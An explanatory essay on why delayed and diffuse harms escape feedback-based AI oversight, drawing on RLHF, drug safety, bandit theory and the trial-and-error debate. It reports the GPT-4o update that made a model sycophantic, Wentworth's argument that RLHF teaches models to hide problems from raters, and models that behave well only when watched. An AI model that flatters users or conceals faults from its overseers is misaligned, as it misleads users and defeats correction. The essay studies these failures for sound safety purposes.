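# Delayed and diffuse harms, and why oversight that learns from feedback misses them

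## What slow harms are and how oversight learns from feedback

Much of the oversight of artificial intelligence works by correction. People use a system, something goes wrong, somebody notices and works out why, and a company or government changes the system or the rules around it. Feedback-based oversight is any process that corrects a system in response to the results of its actions. It ranges from training a chatbot on its users' ratings to laws that apply when a company reports an accident.

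Oversight that learns from feedback works only if someone can see the harm and trace it to the system while correction is still possible. This is harder when a harm appears late, or when it affects many people so slightly that nobody notices it in any one of them. "Slow harms" is a loose label for both kinds.

Testing before release does not depend on the condition, because it tries to predict harm instead of observing it. But testers can only look for failures that somebody has thought of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that real use may produce failures that no prior assessment anticipated, and feedback has to catch those.

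None of this implies that slow harms from AI are common. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that safety work neglects harms that build up through ordinary daily use. They caution that difficulty in detecting a harm is not evidence that it is absent, and that a change in a heavy user is not always evidence of harm, since people often ask for advice because they want to change something.

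### The five-step loop

Learning from harm takes five steps, and each needs the one before it.

1. Exposure: people come into contact with the possible cause, such as a dose of a drug or a period of using an AI system.
2. Harm: some of them end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.
3. Detection: somebody notices that something is wrong. It may be the person harmed, a relative, a doctor or an engineer reading logs.
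4. Attribution: somebody works out that the system caused the harm, or probably did.
5. Correction: whoever controls the system changes, restricts or withdraws it, so that the next people to use it meet something safer.

Most of the difficulty is in establishing what would have happened without AI, since people also become lonely, lose their jobs and make bad decisions for unrelated reasons. The background rate of an outcome is how often it occurs without the suspected cause. Attributing the outcome to that cause usually means showing that it occurs more often among exposed people than the background rate predicts.

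That comparison needs a count of the people exposed as well as the people harmed. If reports of a harm double in a year while the number of users triples, reports per user have fallen by a third. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) calls for exposure figures because they help to distinguish a system that has become more harmful from one that more people have started to use.

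In drug safety, a signal is information that suggests a new link between a cause and a harm and is strong enough to be worth investigating. It falls between noticing a problem and knowing its cause, and it may turn out to be nothing. People who monitor AI systems often use the word more loosely. In the survey by Sidhu and colleagues, for instance, signals include anomalies in a system's operating data and readings that cross a set threshold. For slow harms, the drug-safety meaning is the one that matters, because the operating data may look normal throughout.

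### Where delay breaks the loop, and where spread does

Latency is the time between exposure to a cause and the first visible sign of its harm. A long latency delays detection while exposure continues. If a product gains a million new users a week and causes a harm with a latency of one year, about 52 million people will have started using it by the time the first user shows a sign of harm. Correcting the product instantly at that point would protect later users, but it might do little for anyone in whom the harm is already under way.

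Delay also makes a harm harder to attribute. It is easier to trace an illness to a meal eaten an hour ago than to one eaten a year ago, because there are far fewer other possible causes. With AI, the system that caused the harm may also have been replaced by the time the harm appears. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in slightly under a year to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. A harm that took a year to appear would have surfaced when people were using a noticeably different product. Finally, delay makes a harm harder to correct, since some of the damage may already be permanent and people may have arranged their work or lives around the system that caused it.

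What delay does not do is hide a harm for good. Sooner or later the person affected usually knows that something has happened.

Diffuse harm is spread so thinly across people or decisions that no single case looks like an incident, and it can be diffuse from the first day. For example, if 100 in every 10,000 adults normally develop a certain condition each year, and a product raises that figure to 101 among its users, then 100 million users will have 10,000 extra cases a year. Nothing distinguishes these from the million cases that would have occurred anyway, so someone who examines cases one at a time will never find them, however long they wait.

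When harm is spread out, the feedback loop fails at detection, and if someone suspects harm anyway, it fails again at attribution. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) explain the attribution problem using the usual test of causation: "would this harm have occurred but for the AI?" They argue that when harm accumulates from many small contributions, nobody can answer that question for an individual interaction, and it can be answered, if at all, only for the whole group.

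Patience and good records of who used what and when help with delayed harms, while diffuse harms call for pooling many cases and comparing them with people who had no exposure. Neither remedy helps much with the other problem. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) also separates the two properties in its list of the ways harms develop, using "manifestation latency" for harms that appear only after a long time and "scalability" for harms that are minor individually but severe when repeated across a population.

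A harm can be delayed without being diffuse. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary graduate student, Alice, who asks ChatGPT for affordable summer destinations, rates the conversation, and only later books a trip. Suppose, going a little beyond the paper's scenario, that the assistant had told her she needed no visa, and she found out otherwise at the airport in July. She would have submitted her rating months earlier. But the loss is large and obvious, it falls on one person, and she can probably remember where the advice came from.

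A diffuse harm could occur with hardly any delay in a hospital that uses AI to help read head scans. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, gives the example of systematic bias among specific patient groups, which is not visible in individual cases. A colleague may catch each misread scan the same afternoon, but radiologists also misread scans without AI, so each error looks ordinary. The pattern appears only when somebody sorts the errors by patient group.

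Gradual loss of skill at work is a harm that is both delayed and diffuse. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) calls it a "use-now, pay-later effect". The AI tool saves time today, but when people later have to do the task themselves, they do it less well than they once could. No single day's use causes the loss, and nobody would report a slightly rusty professional as an incident. Skills also fade for other reasons, so some decline would happen even without AI.

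Harm can be spread thinly across one person's conversations as well as across a large population. Li, Jiang and Liu imagine somebody who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and plausible and breaks no rule, but over many sessions the assistant keeps confirming the same account, and other interpretations of the events become harder to consider. The paper presents this as an illustration of a possible harm, not as evidence that it happens. The example shows why a reviewer could read any single reply attentively and still approve it.

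### The same loop at three levels

In AI the loop runs in at least three places, at very different speeds.

The fastest is inside training. A language model begins as a predictor of text, and developers commonly turn it into a helpful assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and people rate them or say which they prefer. Training needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers usually train a second model on these judgements to predict how a person would rate a new answer. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the language model to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. Companies mix several sources of reward. OpenAI mentions correctness, safety and agreement with its written rules of behaviour, as well as whether users like the answer.

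In RLHF, exposure lasts about as long as it takes to read the answer, and raters have to both detect a harm and attribute it within a single rating. Gebreegziabher and colleagues observe that people often give these ratings before they have acted on the answer, checked its claims or met any consequences. Raters therefore mostly miss harms that take more than a few minutes to appear. Worse, an answer that pleases immediately but does damage a month later earns a good rating, and training then makes similar answers more frequent. An overlooked harm can thus become more common under RLHF, rather than just going uncorrected as it would when a regulator overlooks it.

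The next loop is a company repairing a product it has already released. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. By OpenAI's account, the release began on a Thursday and finished on Friday. By Sunday, staff could see from early use that something was wrong, and that night they changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The loop took less than a week from first exposure to correction.

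It could run that quickly because anyone could see the flattery in a single reply, and there was one recent change to blame. The faster loop also failed in this episode. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped make the model more agreeable, and the small group of users who tried the new version before release seemed to like it. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Restoring the old model ended the flattery, but it did not show whether anyone had meanwhile quit a job or broken with a friend on the model's encouragement, which are consequences that take longer to appear.

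The slowest feedback loop is legal. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a "serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report the incident once it has established that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced models that also include incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*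 (2026).

Reporting laws take effect when there is an incident to report, so they are poorly suited to harms that never take the form of one. Sidhu and colleagues describe counting the harm from one model that reaches many people as an open problem. Legislators can wait longer than a rater can, so a law could in principle respond to a harm that takes years to appear. By then, though, many more people will have used the system, and the authorities will want better evidence of cause than a thumbs-down rating.

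### Why rats and medicines are informative

ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so a harm that takes ten years to appear would not be visible yet. Rat poison and medicines offer longer experience with delayed harm. A rat that eats a little of a new bait, falls ill and survives will refuse that bait afterwards, which pest controllers call bait shyness. Poison makers therefore turned to slow-acting poisons, whose symptoms start days after the rat begins to feed, so that the rat could not learn to avoid the bait. This is about as close as anyone has come to deliberately preventing learning from feedback, and researchers can measure both the dose and the delay. Drug regulators, by contrast, have spent decades trying to catch late harms through reporting schemes and long-term comparisons of patients. Both comparisons with AI have limits. People can pool what they know, while a rat relies largely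 on its own experience. An AI product may change every few months and has no standard dose, unlike a medicine with a fixed formula and often a recorded dose, so methods that work for drugs may work less well for AI.

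## Theory: how delay and spread weaken learning from harm

Part of the damage that delay and spread do to learning is plain arithmetic, and it applies to rats, patients and chatbot users alike.

### Harm committed before the first case appears

Suppose 1 million people have used a product, and that number doubles every six months. The product gives 1 in every 1,000 users a serious illness. A person's first use determines whether they will fall ill, but the illness takes three years to appear.

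No cases appear for three years. Then about 1,000 appear among the first million users. By that time the number of people who have used the product has doubled six times, to 64 million, and about 64,000 of them are ill or will be. Withdrawing the product that day would be too late for the 63,000 whose illness has not yet appeared.

If L is the latency and T is the time in which the number of users doubles, the ratio of cases already caused to cases already visible is 2^(L/T). With a latency of three years and a doubling time of six months, the ratio is 64, whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The number of first users doesn't affect the ratio either. Because the ratio grows exponentially with latency, a latency of six years raises it to 4,096.

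| Users double every | Latency 6 months | Latency 1 year | Latency 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 16 | 4,096 |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The top right-hand figure implies growth from 1 million users to about 4 billion, half of humanity, so growth has to slow before the latency period ends. The ratio falls as growth slows. If a product gains a fixed million users a week, the number of hidden cases stays constant while visible cases accumulate, so the ratio approaches one.

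Recognizing the harm also takes time after the latency period ends. If doctors and regulators need another year to connect the illness with the product, that adds two more doublings, and about 256,000 cases become unavoidable before anyone withdraws the product.

Two of the assumptions make the result worse than it would be in many real cases. First, if the harm builds up with continued use, or recedes when people stop, withdrawal helps existing users as well as future ones. Second, latency usually varies from person to person. Suppose that 1 case in 100 shows after six months and the rest after three years. Ten of the first million users would fall ill at six months, when 2 million people had used the product and only 2,000 cases were already unavoidable. If somebody recognised that the product had caused those ten cases, tens of thousands of people could be saved. Whether anybody could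 recognise this depends mostly on how common the illness is among people who don't use the product.

### Rare outcomes and common ones

Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away in sheets, has a background risk of about 0.00012%, or roughly 1 in 800,000, according to *Detecting associations between behavioral addictions and dopamine agonists*, a study of adverse reaction reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. Among 100,000 people who take a new drug, 0.12 cases would be expected by coincidence. The chance of three or more is about 1 in 3,800, so three cases are enough to make the drug a serious suspect. The cancers that revealed the harm from diethylstilbestrol, a hormone drug that doctors prescribed to pregnant women, were also rare enough for a few cases to raise suspicion.

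*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* recommends calculations like this one, and suggests repeating them with the number of cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for unreported cases. The result is still only a signal, because a regulator who checks 10,000 such pairings of a drug with a rare illness should expect two or three coincidences as striking as this one.

Pathological gambling has a background risk of 1.1%, according to the same study of reaction reports. About 1,100 of any 100,000 people will therefore have the condition, whatever drug they take, so three reports are very weak evidence that a drug causes it. The study looked for compulsive behaviour in people taking dopamine agonists, a class of drugs used mainly for Parkinson's disease. It used a three-report threshold that other researchers had proposed for very rare reactions, and includes a warning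 that coincidental reports become more likely as the background risk rises.

Expert judgement of individual cases does not solve this problem. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* cites a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators, who did not know which patients were getting the drug, attributed five deaths to treatment, although three of those five patients had been taking a placebo.

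For a common outcome, then, someone has to compare groups, and the groups have to be large. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the usual approximation for comparing two proportions. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (a × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates in the unexposed and exposed groups, and p̄ is their average. The constant a is 1.96 for 5% significance, a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The constant b is 0.842 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

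Suppose a product raises the rate of some condition from 10% to 10.5%. The terms in the large bracket come to 0.841 and 0.361. Squaring their sum gives 1.444, and dividing by 0.005² gives about 58,000 people per group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take only about 200 per group. Because the denominator is the square of the difference, halving the rise roughly quadruples the number of people needed, so detecting a rise from 10% to 10.25% takes about 229,000 per group. The earlier example of diffuse harm, a rise from 100 to 101 cases in every 10,000 adults, would take nearly 16 million per group.

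Large AI companies have that many users, but finding a group to compare them with is harder. Hickey and colleagues note that statistical power is of little concern in very large registries, but that patients who were not randomly assigned to a treatment may differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Suppose people who choose to use a chatbot were already half a percentage point more likely to be depressed. A comparison would then show depression in 10.5% of users and 10% of non-users even if the chatbot were harmless, and a bigger sample would only make the false result look more certain.

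Random assignment solves that, but the figure of 58,000 holds only if all participants follow their assignment and stay to the end. If 20% drop out, the study has to recruit about 72,000 per group. If half of the comparison group uses a rival product with the same effect, the difference between the groups halves, and the study needs about 230,000 per group.

These problems are common. Hickey and colleagues describe the Arterial Revascularization Trial, which began in 2004 and compared ten-year survival after two versions of heart bypass surgery. Its investigators expected death rates of 25% and 20%, a difference ten times as large as the one above, and calculated that they needed 2,928 patients for 90% power. But 16.4% of the patients assigned to one of the operations did not receive it.

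Most of the slow harms people suspect AI of causing, such as loneliness or fading skills, are common outcomes, so the larger numbers apply.

### Finding the action responsible

Suppose someone has established that heavy users of an assistant do worse after two years, by which time each may have had a thousand conversations with it. To correct the assistant, its developers need to know which replies, or at least which kinds of reply, caused the harm.

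Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem, and it goes back to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) describe it as learning how much an action influenced an outcome from a limited amount of experience. They observe that the feedback from most real decisions is late and noisy, and carries very little information about causes. As tasks get longer, each action also accounts for a smaller part of the result.

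If an outcome is the sum of 100 equal and independent contributions, detecting the effect of any one of them takes roughly 800 complete histories, at the same power and significance as before. With 1,000 contributions, it takes roughly 8,000. A long delay tends to turn a concentrated problem into a diffuse one, because more actions accumulate before the outcome arrives.

The problem already arises in training AI agents, where the delay is only minutes or hours. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, reports one set-up in which agents fixing software took about 64 turns and produced about 131,000 tokens, or fragments of text, per task. Agents are usually scored only once, at the end of the task. If the task fails, the simplest training methods penalize a wrong step at turn 3 and each of the dozens of correct steps after it equally.

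Some standard methods learn very slowly when results are delayed. Temporal-difference learning estimates the value of each step from the estimate for the next one, so information about the final result has to pass backwards through the steps. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct this method's errors grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. Their alternative trains a second model to predict the final result from the whole sequence of actions, then credits each action with the change it made to that prediction. It learned much faster on tasks with delayed rewards, but it trains on completed sequences, so it still can't learn from a sequence until the result is known.

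More records do not always help either. Zhang gives a small proof that logs can be insufficient to determine even whether an action helped or harmed. For example, an assistant might give terse answers to experts and detailed ones to beginners, based on something the log does not record, and everyone does well. Perhaps beginners would also have managed with terse answers, while experts would have given up on detailed ones. Terse answers would then be better overall. Or perhaps experts would have managed with detailed answers, while beginners would have given up on terse ones, which would make detailed answers better. The logs are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can determine which kind of answer is better overall.

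To find out whether an action caused a harm, developers can restore a simulated task to its state just before the action and try a different action. Since nobody can rerun two years of a person's life, the nearest substitute is to randomly assign similar people to different versions of the system.

### What delay costs a learner with good records

Even if attribution is solved, so that every result arrives labelled with the decision that produced it, delay still makes the learner do worse. Mathematicians have worked out how much worse. They measure the loss as regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by choosing the single best option every time.

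In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) derived limits on regret for two kinds of world. In a stochastic world, each option has fixed odds, and every result is drawn independently from them. In an adversarial world, results can follow any pattern, as though an opponent had picked them. Let G be the largest number of results that the learner is waiting for at any one time. With a constant delay, G is the delay, counted in decisions.

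In the stochastic case the cost is additive:

regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + the sum, over all options, of (the option's shortfall from the best) × (its own largest number of missing results)

This assumes that the list of options is finite and that delays don't depend on how results turn out. The order in which results arrive then carries no information, so a learner can use a late result as if it were fresh. The only loss from the delay comes from choosing worse options while waiting.

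In the adversarial case the cost is multiplicative. If f(n) is the limit on regret after n decisions without delay, then

regret with delay ≤ (G + 1) × f(n ÷ (G + 1))

This assumes that the delay does not depend on which option the learner picks. Old results may be misleading about the present, so the method runs G + 1 separate copies of the learner, and each copy waits for its own result before deciding again. Each copy therefore learns from only a fraction of the experience.

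Suppose a learner makes 10,000 decisions and its regret without delay would be the square root of that, 100. Now suppose each result arrives 99 decisions late. In a stochastic world with two options that differ by 0.1 per decision, the delay adds at most about 10, so the total is at most about 110. In an adversarial world, 100 copies of the learner make 100 decisions each. Each copy has a regret of 10, so the total is 1,000.

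Joulani and colleagues proved that these costs were unavoidable only where the learner sees how every option would have done. For learners that see only the results of their own choices, the best adversarial limit by 2025 was also a sum, as Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues (2025) set out in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*. Its extra term is the square root of the total delay, about 995 in the example. Unlike the stochastic cost, this term keeps growing for as long as the learner keeps deciding.

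In a stable world with good records, delay seems to do little harm. In practice, the harm depends on how many decisions are made during the delay. In the example of the illness with a three-year latency, each new user counts as one decision. When the first cases appear, 63 million results are outstanding, each with an expected loss of 1 in 1,000, which again gives a committed harm of 63,000 cases. In the theorem, this is a one-time loss that averages out to nothing over an unlimited future, but 63,000 people are still expected to become ill.

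#### When bad results arrive later than good ones

The reassuring stochastic result also assumes that the delay is unrelated to the outcome. With slow harms the two are closely related, because the benefit is immediate and the damage comes later.

Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions*, studied this case. They mention clinical trials as an example, since some side effects take longer than others to appear. In one simulation, a learner chose among three options for 60,000 rounds. Successes from the best option arrived 5,000 rounds late, as did failures from the two worse ones. All other results arrived immediately, so early on the learner saw only failures from the best option and only successes from the others. A standard algorithm that favours whatever looks most promising chose the worse options at first and never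 made up the loss. Another, which permanently discards options that look inferior, discarded the best one.

They also proved that some of this loss is unavoidable. Two worlds can have different best options but produce identical feedback until the delay has passed, so no algorithm can tell them apart before then.

Their remedy is to count every missing result once as the best possible outcome and once as the worst, and to discard an option only if it loses even on the most favourable count. This works, but it requires waiting. If the options differ by 0.2, the guarantee depends on how long it takes for 95% of the results to arrive. If they differ by 0.02, it depends on the time for 99.5%. The more thinly a harm is spread, the more complete the results have to be, which means waiting for more of the slowest ones.

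An AI developer can use evidence about one kind of reply to learn about similar kinds, but this does not necessarily avoid the problem of delay. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) analyses learners that generalise in a simple way, by describing each option as a list of features. When delay is unrelated to the outcome, it harms these learners no more than others. When delay depends on the outcome, the worst-case loss it causes rises with the square root of the number of features.

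#### When results arrive without labels

Real harms seldom come labelled with the decision that caused them. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that has no such labels and sees only the total of the results that arrive in each round. Delay still adds to the learner's losses rather than multiplying them, provided the learner knows the expected delay or a limit on it. *Stochastic Bandits with Delayed Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2019) also lets the effect of each action spread over several later rounds, so that every observation is a sum of small effects from many past actions. This is about as close as the mathematics comes to the gradual harms that people worry about with AI.

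When feedback doesn't show which action caused it, a learner can repeat one action for so long that nearly all the feedback arriving must come from that action. AI companies instead change their models often. With updates as frequent as those to GPT-4o, harm that takes a year to appear would reflect a mixture of several versions.

Knowing the delay matters for less mathematical learners too. In *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) simulated four kinds of decision-maker, from simple to sophisticated, who had to divide resources between activities. All four found the best division when they judged the delay correctly. When they misjudged it, even the sophisticated ones learned much more slowly, and they often failed to settle on a division or settled on a poor one. Nobody can know the delay in advance for a harm that has not yet been seen.

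### Correction leaves the slow faults behind

*Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) reports two experiments in which people managed a simulated service firm. Longer delays led both ordinary participants and experienced managers to favour strategies that produced quick results, including inferior ones. Repeated corrections to a product can similarly drift towards changes that produce quick results, even if everyone who works on it is competent and well-meaning.

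Suppose a new AI system has 100 faults. Fifty are quick, meaning their harm shows within days, and fifty are slow. After each round of complaints, the developers fix 80% of the remaining quick faults but none of the slow ones, because nobody has complained about those. The quick faults fall from 50 to 10, then to 2, then to 0.4 on average, while the slow ones stay at 50. Slow faults make up 83% of the remaining faults after one round, 96% after two and 99% after three.

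This can happen without anyone intending it. The system has improved and has about half as many faults as before, but complaints have fallen by 99%, so anyone who uses them to measure safety will think the system is nearly faultless.

Even if only 5 of the 100 faults are slow at the start, slow faults make up 87% of those left after three rounds. New faults matter more than the starting mixture. Suppose each round of repairs introduces five quick faults and five slow ones, which is plausible when each repair is a new version of the model. The number of quick faults settles at about six, because the developers keep catching them, while the number of slow faults rises by five each round. After ten rounds there are 100 slow faults and about 106 faults in all, which is more than at release, even though complaints are still down by almost 90%.

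The argument is about the number of faults, not their severity. Fifty slow faults might all be trivial, and the arithmetic gives no reason to think that slow faults are worse than quick ones. The argument also assumes that correction doesn't change how common slow faults are, but RLHF could make some of them more common, and experiments have begun to test this.

Several things, including time and testing before release, would weaken the argument or defeat it altogether. Three rounds of correction at two-month intervals take half a year, so a fault whose harm takes three years to appear will remain after all of them. Once the harm appears, though, people can complain about it as easily as any other. The effect is therefore temporary for delayed harms, although new versions may keep renewing it. Waiting does not make diffuse harms any easier to complain about. Testing before release can also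 remove some faults whose harms would be delayed.

The assumption most open to doubt is that quick and slow faults are separate. A model that flatters people may annoy some of them today and mislead others over a year, and training it to stop flattering would fix both problems. If half of the slow faults share a cause with a quick one, about 25 slow faults remain after three rounds instead of 50, though their share of the remaining faults barely changes, at 98%. If every slow fault shares a cause with a quick one, only about one of the original 100 faults remains, and ordinary correction removes harms that nobody has noticed.

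## Arguments over whether trial and error is enough

Theory alone can't settle whether trial and error is enough to deal with slow harms from AI, because the answer depends on how often they share causes with quick ones, and nobody has measured that. The broader debate over trial and error began long before chatbots.

### The case for learning from mistakes

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote the classic defence of trial and error, *Searching for Safety* (1988). He opened it by contrasting trial and error with "trial without error", under which nobody may try something new until they have shown it is safe. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes him calling the effort to prevent dangers in advance "a mode of control by a central mind".

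Wildavsky thought that demanding safety in advance often makes people less safe, and that people overlook this because the harm is hard to see. If a regulator approves a drug that kills ten people, there are ten deaths to investigate, but if it delays a drug that would have saved a thousand, the thousand die of their disease and nobody holds an inquiry. He also argued that the same thing usually brings both danger and safety. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it for the rest of the week.

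His argument about substitutes applies to slow harms. According to Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, he warned that banning a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use may lead people to replace it with one they know much less about. If a drug has been on sale for thirty years, people have had time to observe effects that take that long to appear, which they can't yet have done with a new replacement.

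The book also responds to an objection from the philosopher Robert Goodin, who was writing about nuclear power. Goodin held that trial and error is acceptable only when errors are small and people can recognise and correct them at once. He thought radiation leaks might fail that test because their effects could stay hidden until it was too late to change policy. Wildavsky replied that nobody can guarantee in advance that errors will be small and visible, so a society that insists on this guarantee will try and learn very little. He argued that many small trials by separate people expose everyone to minor dangers and reveal the major ones early.

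The case for trial and error is strong for technologies that spread through small, separate trials. It fits AI less well, because a company can give the same model to hundreds of millions of people at once. OpenAI rolled out its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in two days. A release like that is one very large trial, and if the model had a fault whose harm was slow to appear, all its users would be exposed before anyone could see the harm.

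AI companies make a version of Wildavsky's case, usually under the name "iterative deployment". In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued for releasing a series of gradually stronger systems, so that the public and governments have time to adapt and the company can learn from real use. For slow harms, the strongest point in this argument is that real use has no substitute, because no laboratory can run a ten-year test on a million people. But the argument supports releasing a product early to some people and keeping track of them much more than it supports releasing it to everyone.

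Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a plan called Bumpers on its Alignment Science Blog. Under the plan, researchers look for signs that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and try to fix the cause. They repeat this until, as best they can tell, the model is well aligned. Then they release it, keep monitoring it, and go back to fixing it if they see substantial warning signs. The plan assumes that a fairly small number of rounds will probably be enough.

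Under Anthropic's plan, the rounds of correction end when warning signs stop. A fault with slow effects may give no warning signs, so repeated correction can leave it in place. Monitoring after release helps only if it continues for long enough and covers the right outcomes. Anthropic wrote the plan, though, for a situation in which powerful AI arrives soon and there isn't time for anything more thorough.

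#### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but gradually. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. In slides on the same argument, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades" and sums up his advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion".

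If that is right, there is much more time to learn from feedback. When hospitals adopt a tool over thirty years, a harm that takes five years to appear will show up before most of them have the tool. The harm that is already bound to happen but hasn't yet appeared also stays small compared with the harm people can see.

But the number of people using a technology can grow quickly even if they use it for only a few hours. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, although that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The low share of hours is reassuring about harms that need long use, such as loss of skill at work. The number of users matters more for harms that a few conversations could cause, and that number rose very fast.

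*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a change can be gradual and still be unlike anything before it. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this in their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, where one heading reads "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable". The concession matters for slow harms because people are more likely to notice a late effect if they have seen something like it before.

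Their argument for resilience doesn't depend on slow adoption. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, a later essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, uses slow adoption to argue about jobs and resilience to argue about misuse. It describes attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading as "brittle" because they rely on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society.

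Resilience can also work against a harm that nobody has detected, which feedback-based oversight can't do. A hospital that makes its radiologists read some scans without AI every week protects their skills whether or not anyone ever proves that the tool erodes them. The hospital does have to guess roughly which ability is at risk and keep paying for the practice sessions while nothing appears to be wrong.

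### Reasons to expect the loop to fail

David Collingridge gave the standard account of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people don't know enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time they know, other industries, laws and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive.

Collingridge doubted that anyone could forecast the effects of a technology well enough to control it in advance. He therefore recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, watching them closely and keeping alternatives available, although people often cite this "dilemma of control" as an argument against trial and error. His position is close to Wildavsky's, except that Collingridge wanted people to put resources into reversibility early on, when there is no evidence that they will need it.

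John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), he grants that humanity probably survives if people can see the problems with AI and fix them one by one, so he thinks safety research should concentrate on the cases where they can't. The two best-known cases are a sudden jump in AI abilities and a system that deliberately behaves well while people are watching, but he also describes others that involve neither.

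Wentworth argues that one way trial and error can fail is by hiding problems. He imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They fix some bugs but also stop the software from reporting errors, and after a while customers have more trouble even though the dashboard looks better. He thinks RLHF does the same thing, because it rewards a model whenever the rater sees no problem, even if there is one that raters tend to miss.

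Wentworth considers the objection that organisations have survived despite constantly rewarding people for hiding problems. He answers that twentieth-century technology was not powerful enough to wipe out humanity. That reply addresses extinction but is weak for ordinary slow harms, where organisations' record of eventually finding hidden problems is some comfort. His description of RLHF also fits a company that relies on raters' immediate impressions better than one that also rewards checked facts and tests for hidden faults.

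Trial and error can also fail when people don't know what to look for. Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did damage that took a long time to appear. He writes that a laboratory test would have had to run for decades on a large scale, and that the world in effect ran that test on itself by using the petrol.

The history of leaded petrol is less clear-cut. Rosner and Markowitz (1985), in *A "Gift of God"?*, describe how five workers died in October 1924 after exposure to the lead additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. The following year, some health experts warned that exhaust fumes could slowly poison the public. A government committee then studied drivers and garage workers for a few months and reported in 1926 that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also said that longer use might have different results, and asked for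 further research. The United States only began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s.

There was an early sign of harm, but it came from doses far higher than the public's, and it could not settle what low doses would do to children over many years. Wentworth is right that a short test missed the harm. The main failure after 1926 was in the follow-up that the committee had asked for.

#### What is easy to measure

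Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, described a slow failure in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). He started from the idea that trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly. For example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But they can't use this method to help Bob decide whether Alice would be good for the country, because no quick result shows whether the help was good.

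Christiano expected that as AI made trial and error more powerful, measurable goals would increasingly prevail over goals that are hard to measure. A police force, for instance, might reduce complaints by suppressing them, and make people feel safer when they are not. For a while people would notice and choose better measures. Eventually, in what Christiano called "going out with a whimper", the system would become too complicated for them to follow, perhaps without any single moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

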